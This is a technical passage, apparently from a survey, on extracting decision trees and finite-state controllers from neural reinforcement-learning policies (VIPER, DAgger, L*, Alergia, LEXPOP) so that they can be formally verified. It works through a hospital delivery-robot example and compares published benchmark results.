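In the largest comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) extracted about 40,000 small policies from trained networks. DAgger did better than plain imitation both on classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on simulated robots. Their averages combine trees with linear policies and small networks, so they don't show how large the difference is for trees alone. Plain imitation is still used. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, used CART to fit their drone trees to 100,000 recorded state-action pairs.

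### VIPER, line by line

DAgger treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad, but the choice of action hardly matters in many states and decides the outcome in a few. A small tree can't match the network in every state, so Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER ("Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction"), which uses the network's estimates of future reward to decide where accuracy matters most.

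Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the network chooses every later action. Let V(s) be the expected total reward if the network chooses the current action too. VIPER then goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset, and use the network itself as the current policy.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes.
3. Label every state it visits with the network's action.
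4. Add these labelled states to the dataset, which keeps those from all earlier rounds.
5. Draw a new dataset from the old one at random, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight, w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
6. Fit a tree to the new dataset with CART. This tree becomes the current policy.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N rounds, then return the tree that earned the most reward in test runs.

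The weight in step 5 is the reward that the agent would lose by taking the worst action in that state. States with higher weights appear more often in the new dataset, so CART can take the weights into account without modification.

Some training methods estimate a Q-function, but others produce a network that outputs only a probability for each action. For these networks, Bastani and his co-authors use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. If the weight is the gap between the highest and lowest of these values, a state in which the network picks one of two actions with probability 0.99 gets a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, and a state in which it picks each half the time gets 0. The weight then measures how unevenly the network divides probability between the actions, which may differ from how much the choice of action matters.

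The performance bound starts from an exact equation. The expected reward that a tree loses compared with the network is the sum, over the T steps, of the average value of V(s) − Q(s, tree's action) in the states the tree visits. Each term is zero if the tree agrees with the network and at most w(s) if it doesn't. A policy that rarely disagrees in states with high weights therefore can't lose much reward. Now let J be the expected total reward with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. The bound is

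J(extracted policy) ≤ J(network) + T·ε + a term that barely grows with T

where ε is the weighted error of the best policy of the permitted kind on the collected data. DAgger's factor u has gone, because the weights already contain the cost of each mistake. The bound can be much tighter than DAgger's if the policy is accurate in the few critical states. Bastani and his co-authors also construct an environment in which the policy that agrees with the network more often earns less.

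The bound does not strictly apply to VIPER's trees. The proof covers a related algorithm, Q-DAgger, and requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so Bastani and his co-authors call the CART step a heuristic. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the horizon, but their main experiment used 80 rounds.

Even where it applies, the bound limits only the loss of expected reward. It doesn't limit how often the policy breaks a rule, unless breaking the rule reduces the reward by a corresponding amount.

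### One resampling step in the corridor

The reward example from the previous section shows how much this matters. Pulling over was worth 6 points, and driving on towards a person three metres away was worth 10 − 0.8c, where c is the penalty for blocking them.

Suppose the dataset contains 100 states, 90 with an empty corridor and 10 with a person three metres ahead, and the network always takes the best action. In the empty corridor, driving on is worth 10 and pulling over 6, so each state has a weight of 10 − 6 = 4. With a penalty of 20, driving on towards the person is worth −6 and pulling over 6, so each state with a person has a weight of 6 − (−6) = 12. The empty states have a total weight of 90 × 4 = 360 and the states with a person 10 × 12 = 120, so weighting raises the share of states with a person from 10% to 120/480 = 25%.

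Other penalties give very different results:

| Penalty for blocking | Network's action near the person | Weight of that state | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | drive on | 4 | 10% |
| 4 | drive on | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5 | either | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | pull over | 0.8 | 2% |
| 20 | pull over | 12 | 25% |

If the reward ignores blocking, VIPER gives a state with a person in the way the same weight as an empty corridor. A moderate penalty for blocking lowers that weight. At a penalty of 6, the network gives way but values doing so only slightly more than driving on, so VIPER cuts the share of these states in the training data to a fifth of what it was. At a penalty of 5, both actions are worth 6 points, so these states disappear from the data. A tree that always drives at people would then earn as much reward as one that always pulls over, and the bound on lost reward would not distinguish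 them.

A small share matters because CART chooses tests by how much they reduce mixing. When the states in which the robot gives way make up 25% of the data, separating them from the rest lowers the Gini index by 0.375. At 2%, it lowers the index by about 0.04. A realistic dataset contains many other distinctions and the tree has a limited number of tests, so CART may never add a test for a distinction that lowers the index so little.

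VIPER would also work if each state were weighted by how much the worst action would raise the probability of blocking someone, assuming the network chose every later action. In this example the weight is 0.8 with a person three metres ahead and 0 in an empty corridor. The equation behind VIPER's bound holds for any quantity that adds up over the steps, so using these weights would bound how much more often the extracted policy blocks people than the network does, again for a convex loss. The hospital would have to estimate the blocking probabilities separately, from the corridor model or from simulations, and mix the new weights with the old ones so that the tree still learned to drive down an empty corridor.

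Weighting these states more heavily would make the tree a closer copy of the network, but not necessarily make its behavior more considerate. If the network drives at people when its load is urgent, the tree must do the same for the model checker to detect the problem.

### Tree sizes and returns

In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger for the same score. The neural network took the screen as input, while the tree received a few numbers, such as the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score of 21. The smallest DAgger tree with a perfect score had 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. Smaller trees also take less time to verify.

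In half-cheetah, a simulation of a running two-legged robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes. Its return was 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* started from a better half-cheetah network, with a return of 8,898, and limited the tree to 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes. That tree's return was only 5,023, and the paper suggests that the size limit was probably the cause.

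VIPER's weights helped less in later comparisons with small trees. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams et al., 2024) compares VIPER with a simpler DAgger-style method. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, VIPER scored 457 at depth 5 and 480 at depth 8, while the simpler method scored 446 and 476. On LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, VIPER did slightly worse at both depths. In the study by Kohler and colleagues, a version of VIPER's weighting did best on Atari games, but unweighted DAgger did best on simulated robots.

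The results for LunarLander also vary widely between studies. *DiPRL* (2026) reports a much better VIPER tree than Marton and his co-authors do, and two studies found trees that beat the networks they came from:

| Study | Method | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marton and colleagues | VIPER, depth 5 | −200 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | VIPER, depth 8 | −169 | 241 |
| *DiPRL* | VIPER | 164 | 283 |
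| Vasić and colleagues | VIPER, best tree up to depth 20 | about 215 | 191 |
| *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* | plain imitation, up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

The size of the tree probably explains much of this, although the networks and set-ups differ too. On DoorKey, a small puzzle with a key and a locked door, *DiPRL* reports a score of 0.55 for VIPER and 0.97 for the network, while Marton and his co-authors report 0.96 for VIPER, level with their network. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how an extraction method will do on the hospital's robot, so the hospital has to measure how well its own tree performs.

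If a tree outperforms the network it was extracted from, the two must behave differently somewhere. The better performance helps someone who plans to use the tree, but the difference may mislead someone who is studying the tree to learn about the network.

### Features, depth and pruning

A tree can only test the features it receives. If the hospital's network reads camera images, someone has to supply a program that turns them into distances and loads, and the tree's behaviour then also depends on that program. The features should include everything the rule mentions, for the reason given about uniforms in the previous section.

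The choice of features also affects the tree's size. An ordinary test compares one feature with one threshold, so a tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of tests. Vasić and colleagues show this on a square grid with exits on the left and right, where the best direction depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. The tree needs 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. In the corridor, whether the robot should pull over might depend on distance and speed together. If the time until it reaches the person were a feature, the tree could need only one test. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead allows tests that combine several features. Such trees can be smaller, but each test is harder to read.

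Vasić and his co-authors increased the depth of VIPER trees until returns and agreement with the network stopped improving, which happened at depth 8 for pole balancing, 20 for LunarLander and 30 for Pong. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves and one of depth 20 can have over a million, but CART creates only the leaves for which it has data.

Another approach is to grow a large tree and then prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares ways to do this. The method that did best in most environments runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the cut only if the return has not fallen too far. Otherwise, it halves the batch and tries again. On a version of LunarLander, pruning shrank the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its return fell from about 90% to 78%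 of the network's.

Pruning rarely visited branches is risky for an ethical rule. A branch for patients on crutches may be used once in a thousand trips, which makes it one of the first candidates for removal. The check on returns protects rarely visited nodes only if they are crucial to the reward. The hospital could exempt branches that handle people at close range. If it wants a surrogate for the network, it also has to compare the tree with the network again after pruning, since two policies can earn similar returns with different actions.

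### Mixtures and teams

MoËT, by Vasić and his co-authors, replaces the single tree with several and adds a gate that sets how much each one counts. The gate uses weighted sums of the features, so it can draw slanted boundaries. Training alternates between fitting the trees to the states the gate assigns them and adjusting the gate to suit the trees. A stricter version always follows the single tree with the highest gate weight, so the whole policy can be translated into a logical formula for a solver.

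In pole balancing, the best mixture consisted of two trees with no tests, one for "left" and one for "right", so the policy was a single inequality over four features. It agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6. On LunarLander, the best mixture had a return above 260, compared with about 215 for VIPER. Verifying the pole-balancing mixtures took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, judged the improvement over VIPER too small to justify the more complicated policy. That seems right if people have to read the policy, but less so if only a solver has to and the extra agreement with the network is in states that matter to the rule.

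Milani and her co-authors study teams. If a hospital has two delivery robots, a version of VIPER they call IVIPER extracts a tree for each robot separately, while the other robot still follows its network. Each tree may then work well with a network but badly with the other tree. For instance, the two robots might pull over to opposite walls and leave no room between them.

MAVIPER grows the agents' trees together, one level at a time. While choosing a test for one agent, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do and drops training examples in which too few of them would act correctly. It also weights the examples differently from IVIPER, which uses the reward an agent would lose by taking its worst action if the others acted as their networks do. MAVIPER averages that loss over the actions the others might take.

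The difference shows in a game where two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to work out which one is real. With trees of depth 4, tested against a range of adversaries, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded about 77% of the time and IVIPER's 33%. Both IVIPER defenders based their choices mostly on the real target, while each MAVIPER defender concentrated on a different target. In other tasks the two methods often performed about equally well. The games lasted only 25 steps and involved a handful of agents, so the results are weak evidence of how either method would perform in a hospital with many robots.

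### Training a tree directly

An extracted tree may not reproduce the network's policy exactly. If the hospital only needs a policy it can verify, it can build a tree directly, without a network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) searches for a small tree that performs well in a known MDP, using templates that represent many trees at once. SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, trains a tree by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a known MDP.

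Decision trees are hard to train with reinforcement learning, which usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments. A tree's output jumps when an observation crosses a threshold, so a tiny change to the threshold usually has no effect and gives no gradient to follow. SYMPOL uses the hard thresholds when the tree acts, but calculates the adjustments as if each test changed smoothly from "no" to "yes". A neural network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished policy doesn't need it. Because a change to the top test can redirect every observation, SYMPOL also collects more experience between updates as training goes on.

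The resulting trees had about 50 nodes on average. On a pendulum swing-up task, SYMPOL's return was −323, compared with −854 for an extracted tree of depth 8 and −191 for a network. On LunarLander, its return was −57, better than the small extracted trees in the same study but far below the network's 241.

A small tree can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the returns. In a grid world with lava, a SYMPOL tree reached the goal every time. The tests at its nodes showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, but not to look for the goal. When Marton and his co-authors moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained a tree with random positions, and it solved the task.

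However, a SYMPOL tree is not a surrogate for the hospital's network, because it isn't trained to imitate that network. A proof about the tree therefore doesn't apply to a network already in use. To rely on such a proof, the hospital would have to replace the network with the tree and accept any loss of performance.

Training the tree directly doesn't remove the difference between reward and rule either. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested SYMPOL trees that earned nearly perfect returns in pole balancing. They could not prove for any of the trees that the pole and the cart would stay within their limits for 200 steps, and for one the proof reached only 27 steps. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the verifier overestimates the set of states a tree can reach. But the reward in this task depends entirely on staying within those limits, while the hospital's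 reward may not depend on whether anyone is blocked.

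## Extracting a finite-state controller from a policy with memory

Suppose the hospital adds a loudspeaker to its robot so that the robot can ask a person in its way to step aside. It should ask only once. If the person is still there a moment later, they may be deaf or on crutches, so the robot should pull over and wait.

The robot observes "person within two metres" both before and after it has asked. A tree that uses only the current observation must act the same way in both situations, so it either asks at every step or never asks. A tree that chooses at random does little better. If it asks with probability q and pulls over with probability 1 − q whenever someone is near, the probability that it asks first and then pulls over is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

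Designers can give the tree a feature such as "asked at the last step" if they know in advance which past events matter. Giving it the last few observations in full is more general, but the robot's original twelve observations form 12³ = 1,728 possible three-step histories, and the tree still has no information about anything older.

Many policies for such tasks are recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, from each step to the next and updates it with every observation. These numbers may record whether the robot has asked, but that information isn't labeled. Extraction replaces the hidden state with a small number of memory states that a model checker can handle.

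### The formal definition

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a finite-state controller by four components:

- N, a finite set of memory states
- n₀, the memory state in which the controller starts
- δ(a | n, z), the action function, which gives the probability of action a in memory state n after observation z
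- η(n′ | n, z), the memory update, which gives the probability that n′ is the next memory state

Two memory states are enough for a robot that asks once, and every probability is 0 or 1:

| Memory state | Observation | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| not asked | empty | drive on | not asked |
| not asked | person | ask | asked |
| asked | person | pull over | asked |
| asked | empty | drive on | not asked |

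In the definition above, the memory update doesn't depend on which action the controller drew. This matters for the rule because a robot that asks with probability 0.5 and otherwise pulls over can't record in its memory whether it asked. Carr, Jansen and Topcu's *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) solves this problem with a definition that lets the update depend on the action as well.

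Some studies use *Moore machines*, in which the action depends on the memory state alone. The robot would then need at least three memory states, one for each action, so the sizes that different studies report are not directly comparable. Size matters because each state in the model checker's model pairs a corridor state with a memory state, so each extra memory state enlarges the model.

### Rounding the hidden state

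In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turn the hidden state into memory states by rounding it. Rounding each number separately would give far too many combinations, so they first compress the hidden state with an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each unit in that layer, called the *quantised bottleneck*, can only take the values −1, 0 or 1, so two units allow at most nine codes and three allow at most 27.

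The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that only rounded codes pass from one step to the next.
4. If performance drops, train the modified network further until its action probabilities match the original's.
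5. Run the modified network, treat each distinct code as a memory state or an observation, and record which memory state follows each pair.
6. Merge memory states that the recorded behaviour gives no reason to keep apart.

Rounding, like the hard thresholds in a tree, leaves no gradient to follow, so Koul and his co-authors calculate the adjustments as if the rounding weren't there. They also pass each value through 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x) before rounding. This curve is flat around zero, which makes it easier for a unit to settle on 0.

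They tested the method on problems where they knew the smallest correct machine. One was to decide whether a string contains an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four memory states. With 16 units in the bottleneck, they extracted 316 memory states, and minimising reduced these to the correct four. With eight units, they extracted 192, and minimising left 115, with an accuracy of 96%. A bottleneck that is too narrow can produce a larger machine because the machine needs extra states to reproduce the errors the bottleneck introduces.

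The machine extracted from a network that plays the Atari game Pong had about 380 memory states. Minimising it to three or four states preserved the network's perfect score. The three-state machine had one state per action, and its next state depended only on the observation, so the network didn't need its memory to play Pong. In Bowling, the minimised machine played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen.

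Extraction worked less well on Breakout, where the network scored 773 and the extracted machines scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machines didn't press it. The autoencoders reproduced common hidden states well but this rare one badly. Koul and his co-authors tried to broaden the training data by having the network play part of each game with 30% random actions, but that wasn't enough. A patient who doesn't move when asked may be equally rare in the hospital's recordings, so the hospital would have to stage such encounters in its simulator.

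The hidden states can also be grouped without changing the network. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (*Differentiable Exact Learning*, 2026) run the network, connect any two hidden states closer than some distance ε, and treat each connected group as a memory state. They then merge groups until each combination of group and observation leads to only one next group. If merging produces a contradiction, they halve ε and start again. They applied this to small recurrent models that had learned tasks such as binary addition from step-by-step demonstrations, and proved that the extracted controllers add numbers of any length correctly. Extraction can therefore be exact, at least when a small controller can carry out the procedure the network has learned.

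### More memory or more training

Koul and colleagues used their bottleneck to understand a given network. In 2020, Carr and colleagues adapted it to find a policy that satisfies a temporal-logic formula in a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state.

A five-state example in their work shows how much one extra memory state can help. The agent starts in one of three states that look identical and has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. If it has one memory state and always chooses "up", it succeeds a third of the time. With two memory states, it can try "up" and then "down", which meets the requirement.

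Their method repeats four steps:

1. Insert a bottleneck of B units into the network and read off a controller with at most 3ᴮ memory states. The observations are already finite, so they need no second autoencoder.
2. Combine the controller with the POMDP and run a model checker. If the formula holds, stop.
3. If it fails, collect the pairs of state and memory state that are critical to the failure, and measure how evenly the controller spreads its probability over the actions there.
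4. If it spreads the probability evenly, train the network on more data from those states. If it clearly prefers one action, increase B by one and extract again.

The measure in step 3 is entropy:

H = −Σₐ μ(a) log μ(a)

Here μ(a) is the probability of action a, and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions, so H runs from 0 for a certain choice to 1 for an even spread. If the robot has three actions and splits its probability equally between asking and pulling over, H is about 0.63. Carr and his co-authors use a threshold of 0.5, so this robot would get more training. (The outline of the 2020 paper has the two remedies the other way round, but its detailed account and the 2021 paper agree on this version.)

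They interpret an even spread as a sign that the network is guessing in situations it has rarely seen. But if one memory state covers both "asked" and "not asked", the extracted controller may also split its probability even though the network's choice is clear in each case. More training would not help much then. In their measurements on well-trained networks, controllers with more memory states had lower entropy, so the test probably fails to distinguish the two causes sometimes.

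On most of their benchmarks, the benefit of extra memory levelled off at six to eight memory states. In one benchmark, a rover checks rocks with an unreliable sensor before drilling them. With a single memory state, the best controller drilled nothing and drove straight to the exit. On a five-by-five grid with a moving obstacle, an extracted controller with eight memory states reached its target safely with probability 0.95, while PRISM-POMDP, a conventional solver, ran out of memory. The 2020 abstract describes the results as within 2% of optimal, but that doesn't hold for every row of the paper's table. On another five-by-five grid, the controller's expected cost was 5.91, compared with 5.42 for another conventional solver.

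The 2021 paper also handles rules about the past. It translates the formula into a small automaton that tracks progress, such as whether the agent has already visited a required place, and trains the network on data from the model combined with this automaton. This raised the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.85 on one small delivery task and made little difference on most others.

The hospital could apply only part of this method to a robot already in use. It could add memory states to the extracted controller to copy the network more closely, but further training would produce a different network from the one the robot is running.

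### Learning by questions

If the hospital can't see the hidden state, it can still ask what the network would do after any sequence of observations. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, builds a machine from the answers. It relies on the principle that two histories belong to the same memory state if and only if they lead to identical behaviour for every continuation, as Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) put it in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*.

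L* uses two types of query. A *membership query* gives the network a sequence of observations and records its action. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed complete controller always matches the network. If it doesn't, the query returns a *counterexample*, here a sequence of observations on which the two differ.

Suppose that while a person stays in the way, the hospital's network repeats an unwanted cycle of asking once and then pulling over for two steps. The two observations are "empty" and "person". L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the action the network takes on the last observation.

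At first, the table has a row for the empty history and a column for each observation. If the corridor is empty, the network drives on, and if a person is there, it asks. L* then extends the history by one observation. After "empty", the network acts as it did at the start. After "person", it pulls over if the person is still there, so L* gives this history its own row. L* keeps adding rows until every one-step extension matches an existing row, and the table is then *closed*.

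Two rows are enough to close the observation table. The extension "person, person" looks the same as "person" because the network pulls over next in both cases. L* therefore proposes a controller with two memory states, the same well-behaved one tabulated in the formal definition above. This controller is wrong because the network asks again on the fourth person in a row, which L* has missed because it has queried at most three.

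An equivalence query should return that sequence of four as a counterexample. L* adds all its beginnings to the table as rows and finds that the table is no longer *consistent*: "person" and "person, person" have identical rows, but one more "person" leads to different rows. It adds a column for two people in a row to separate them. The distinct rows are now:

| History | then empty | then person | then person, person |
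|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | drive on | ask | pull over |
| person | drive on | pull over | pull over |
| person, person | drive on | pull over | ask |

After three consecutive people, the row matches the starting row again, so the new controller cycles through three memory states. A reader can see from the controller that the robot asks at every third step.

The extraction depended on the counterexample, but no practical procedure can answer equivalence queries about a large network exactly, because there are too many histories to try. The usual substitute is to compare the controller with the network on random sequences. If they differ on 1% of sequences, a test of 300 random sequences will miss the difference about 5% of the time. The robot's habit is much rarer. If each step has a person with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a run of 20 steps contains a person on four consecutive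 steps about once in 650 runs. A test of 300 random runs would then miss the habit about 63% of the time. Independent steps are also a poor model of a corridor, because people stand still, so the hospital should include sequences in which one person stays put.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) found a better way to approximate L*'s equivalence queries for recurrent networks whose hidden states are available. They divide the hidden states into a few coarse regions and compare the resulting rough automaton with the one L* proposes. They then run the network on an input where the two automata disagree. If the network contradicts L*'s automaton, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse and have to be split. This directs the search to inputs where a difference is likely, though it can still stop before finding a difference that exists.

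L* works best with few observations and deterministic actions. Its table for the two-state robot with all twelve original observations has 25 rows and 12 columns, or 300 entries. For a benchmark in the next subsection with about 158,000 observations, the table for a controller with three memory states would need roughly 75 billion entries. Stochastic actions are a problem because repeating the same query can produce different answers. If a robot asks again with probability 5% at each step, recording only its most likely action would hide this behavior, even though the robot has a 64% chance of asking again at least once in twenty steps.

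### Learning from recorded runs

Hudák and colleagues extract controllers using only recordings of a policy's behaviour. Their system, LEXPOP, trains a recurrent network on a simulator of a known POMDP, records about a million steps of the network's behaviour, and builds a controller from the recording. The model checker Storm then computes the controller's exact value. The paper compares two ways of building the controller.

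One is *Alergia*, an older algorithm for learning probabilistic automata. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges pairs of nodes if the behaviour recorded after them is statistically compatible, including in all the branches that follow. Finally, it estimates the probabilities from the counts. The merged nodes are the memory states. The controller draws its action and next memory state together, so the memory state can record which action the controller took.

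Which histories Alergia can distinguish depends on the amount of data. Suppose there are 200 records of the network meeting the same person again after asking, and it pulled over in 190 of them and asked again in ten. For patients on crutches there are only four such records, and the network asked again in one. The χ² test, the type LEXPOP uses, gives 3.1 for this difference, below the usual 5% threshold of 3.84, so Alergia would merge the two histories. The controller would then repeat the request about 5% of the time with everybody. With 40 records of patients on crutches and the same rate of one in four, χ² would be about 17 and the histories would stay separate.

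The other way is to train a new network, called a *self-interpretable network*, to imitate the recorded actions. Its memory passes through a layer with a fixed number of options, one per memory state. A hard choice between options would block the gradient, so during training the layer outputs a blend of options that gradually narrows to one. After training, the team feeds in every combination of memory state and observation and records the action probabilities and the next memory state. Unlike with Koul's bottleneck, the team can set the number of memory states directly, and memory updates can be random.

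They compared both with SAYNT, a leading solver that searches for controllers without a neural network, and gave it 30 minutes per model. The last three rows show the probability of reaching a target and the others a total reward. Higher is better throughout:

| Model | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia (memory states) | Self-interpretable network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
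| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers did better than SAYNT on the five largest models, about as well on the maze, and clearly worse on the rocks benchmark. Every self-interpretable network in this comparison used three memory states, but that was the maximum the team had set, so the results don't show that the networks' own memories are that simple. The team had also designed these networks to rely on memory as little as possible. Alergia set controller sizes automatically, and its larger controllers took up to six times as long to verify.

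LEXPOP also searches for one controller that works across a whole family of POMDPs, much as a hospital might want one robot for many ward layouts. After each round of training, a tool finds the family member on which the extracted controller does worst and adds it to the training set. In a drone task with 3,200 variants, the controllers reached the target with probability 0.59 on average in the worst variant, compared with 0.01 for RFPG, a competing method. The comparison is less even because RFPG was so slow there that the team had to restrict it to one memory state. RFPG did better on the two families with the smallest models, which have 86 and 380 states.

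In one of these harder tasks, which involved large-scale obstacle avoidance, the gap between the network and its extracted controller widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when the team let the imitating network use its continuous memory without restricting it to a few memory states. This showed that the imitation had worked and that the controller had too few memory states. The hospital could run the same test on a poor controller to decide whether to collect more data or allow more memory.

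### Camera images and transformers

Pan and colleagues extend L* to robot arms that work from camera images, using only a fixed set of recordings. They cluster the images into a finite set of symbols and train a recurrent network to summarise each history as a list of numbers. To answer a membership query, they search the recordings for moments with a similar history. If what follows those moments resembles no existing memory state, they add a new one. They replace the equivalence query with a check of whether each test recording can follow some path through the machine with roughly the right actions.

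In a task where the arm inserts a peg into a hole, the machine retains a useful transition back to an earlier state, so the arm tries again after a failed attempt. But the machine supplies only a coarse action, the average of those recorded at that point, and a second neural network adds a correction. If half the recordings pass a person on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight at the person. A proof about the machine alone would therefore cover neither the correction nor the robot's actual path.

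They also applied the method to FLOWER, a large *transformer*-based robot policy that takes images and instructions as input. Transformers usually process a window of recent inputs all at once and don't carry a hidden state from step to step, so there is no obvious place to insert Koul's memory bottleneck. Pan and colleagues instead clustered the transformer's internal representations of images and instructions. The combined system completed a five-stage task 96.8% of the time, against 90.6% for FLOWER, and a harder task 28.2% of the time, against 15.9%. These gains are useful for a robot but, as with the trees that outperformed their networks, they are weak evidence that the extraction was faithful. LEXPOP's two methods treat the policy as a black box and could in principle work on a transformer, but Hudák and colleagues tested them only on recurrent networks.

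### Which method fits which policy

| Method | What it requires | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised bottleneck | hidden states, and often further training | images or symbols | deterministic or stochastic |
| L* | answers about any sequence of observations | few symbols | deterministic |
| Alergia | recorded runs | symbols, preferably few | stochastic |
| Self-interpretable network | recorded runs | many symbols | stochastic |
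| Extended L* of Pan and colleagues | recorded runs and an image encoder | images | continuous movements |

A hospital that has bought a sealed robot can't use the bottleneck. If the robot's software accepts any sequence of test inputs and its actions are deterministic, L* is attractive because it can test events missing from the recordings, such as a person standing still for an hour. But it may also test impossible sequences, in which people vanish and reappear, and the controller may then need extra memory states to describe behaviour that never occurs in the corridor.

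Recordings are the better source for stochastic policies. Hudák and colleagues expect Alergia to have trouble with large sets of observations, although it performed as well as the self-interpretable network on the evade task, which has 158,000 observations. The self-interpretable network is easier to keep small, but someone has to choose the size limit, and with a limit of one state the robot could not remember that it had asked.

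### Signs of a failed extraction

If an extraction is working well, the controller should stop changing as more runs are added. For one of Papazov and colleagues' networks, the extracted graph stopped changing after 23 runs. If the number of memory states keeps rising with each new batch, the method may be storing individual runs. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) extracted 1,274 memory states from a network that played the Atari game Boxing, and found no point at which the next state depended on the screen. The game was deterministic, so the machine was in effect a recording of one match. When they added randomness to Atari games, different matches produced mostly separate sets of states. They suggest that either the rounding is inadequate or the networks do store many separate routines. In the second case,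 no small controller would be faithful.

A controller can also match the network on every short run but differ on longer ones, as the two-state proposal from L* did. Papazov and colleagues deliberately built such a controller for binary addition. It reproduces every step of the correct procedure for numbers of up to three digits, but stops too early on some longer ones. It has 14 states and the correct controller has 11, so choosing a small controller does little to prevent this error.

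They also prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute an input length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. The proof concerns controllers that can write on an unlimited grid. For finite machines without one, such a length does exist. If the network has k possible hidden states and the controller has m memory states, any difference between them appears in some run shorter than k + m steps. But a hidden state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values, so this bound is useless in practice. It makes more sense to test on runs much longer than those used for extraction, and on repetitive ones. Papazov and colleagues test addition on numbers that repeat a single digit, because an earlier system had done well on random numbers but failed on some of these.

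The most important failure for an ethical rule is a memory state that combines situations where the rule applies differently. Danesh and colleagues show four Pong screens that a person would see as quite unrelated but that lead to the same state of a minimised machine. Minimising a complete machine merges two memory states only if the controller would always act identically after either one, so it doesn't change what the robot does. But it can mislead a reader, because the "asked" state in the robot's controller covers both "asked this person" and "asked someone else who has just left as this person arrived". A model checker can still test the rule "ask each person once" if the corridor model itself records who has been asked.

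Machines extracted from recordings are rarely complete, which makes minimising them riskier. The table has blanks for combinations that never occurred, and the algorithm may fill them in whatever way allows the most merging. This is probably one reason why the score of one LunarLander machine fell from 205 to 147 when Danesh and colleagues minimised it from 1,389 memory states to 19. Rounding and statistical merging can do similar damage by combining histories after which the network acts differently.

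The hospital can look for such mergers directly by taking all the recorded moments that share a memory state and an observation, then splitting them by a fact in the rule, such as whether the robot has already asked this person. It can then compare the network's actions in the two groups. If the network pulls over in 99% of the moments after it has asked and in 20% of the others, the controller has lost a distinction that the network makes and that is needed to check the rule.

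## Measuring how closely the surrogate follows the network

Once the hospital has a tree or a controller, it needs to know how closely this surrogate follows the network. There are several measures, and a surrogate can do well on one and badly on another. Each result also depends on which states are tested.

### The share of states with the same action

The usual measure of fidelity is the share of sampled states with the same action. For a sample of n states,

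fidelity = (1/n) Σₛ 1[surrogate(s) = network(s)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. *ReShap* (2026), which extracts interpretable policies for Atari games and other tasks, scores them this way, and the 97.9% that Farooq and Iqbal report for their drones is the same measure.

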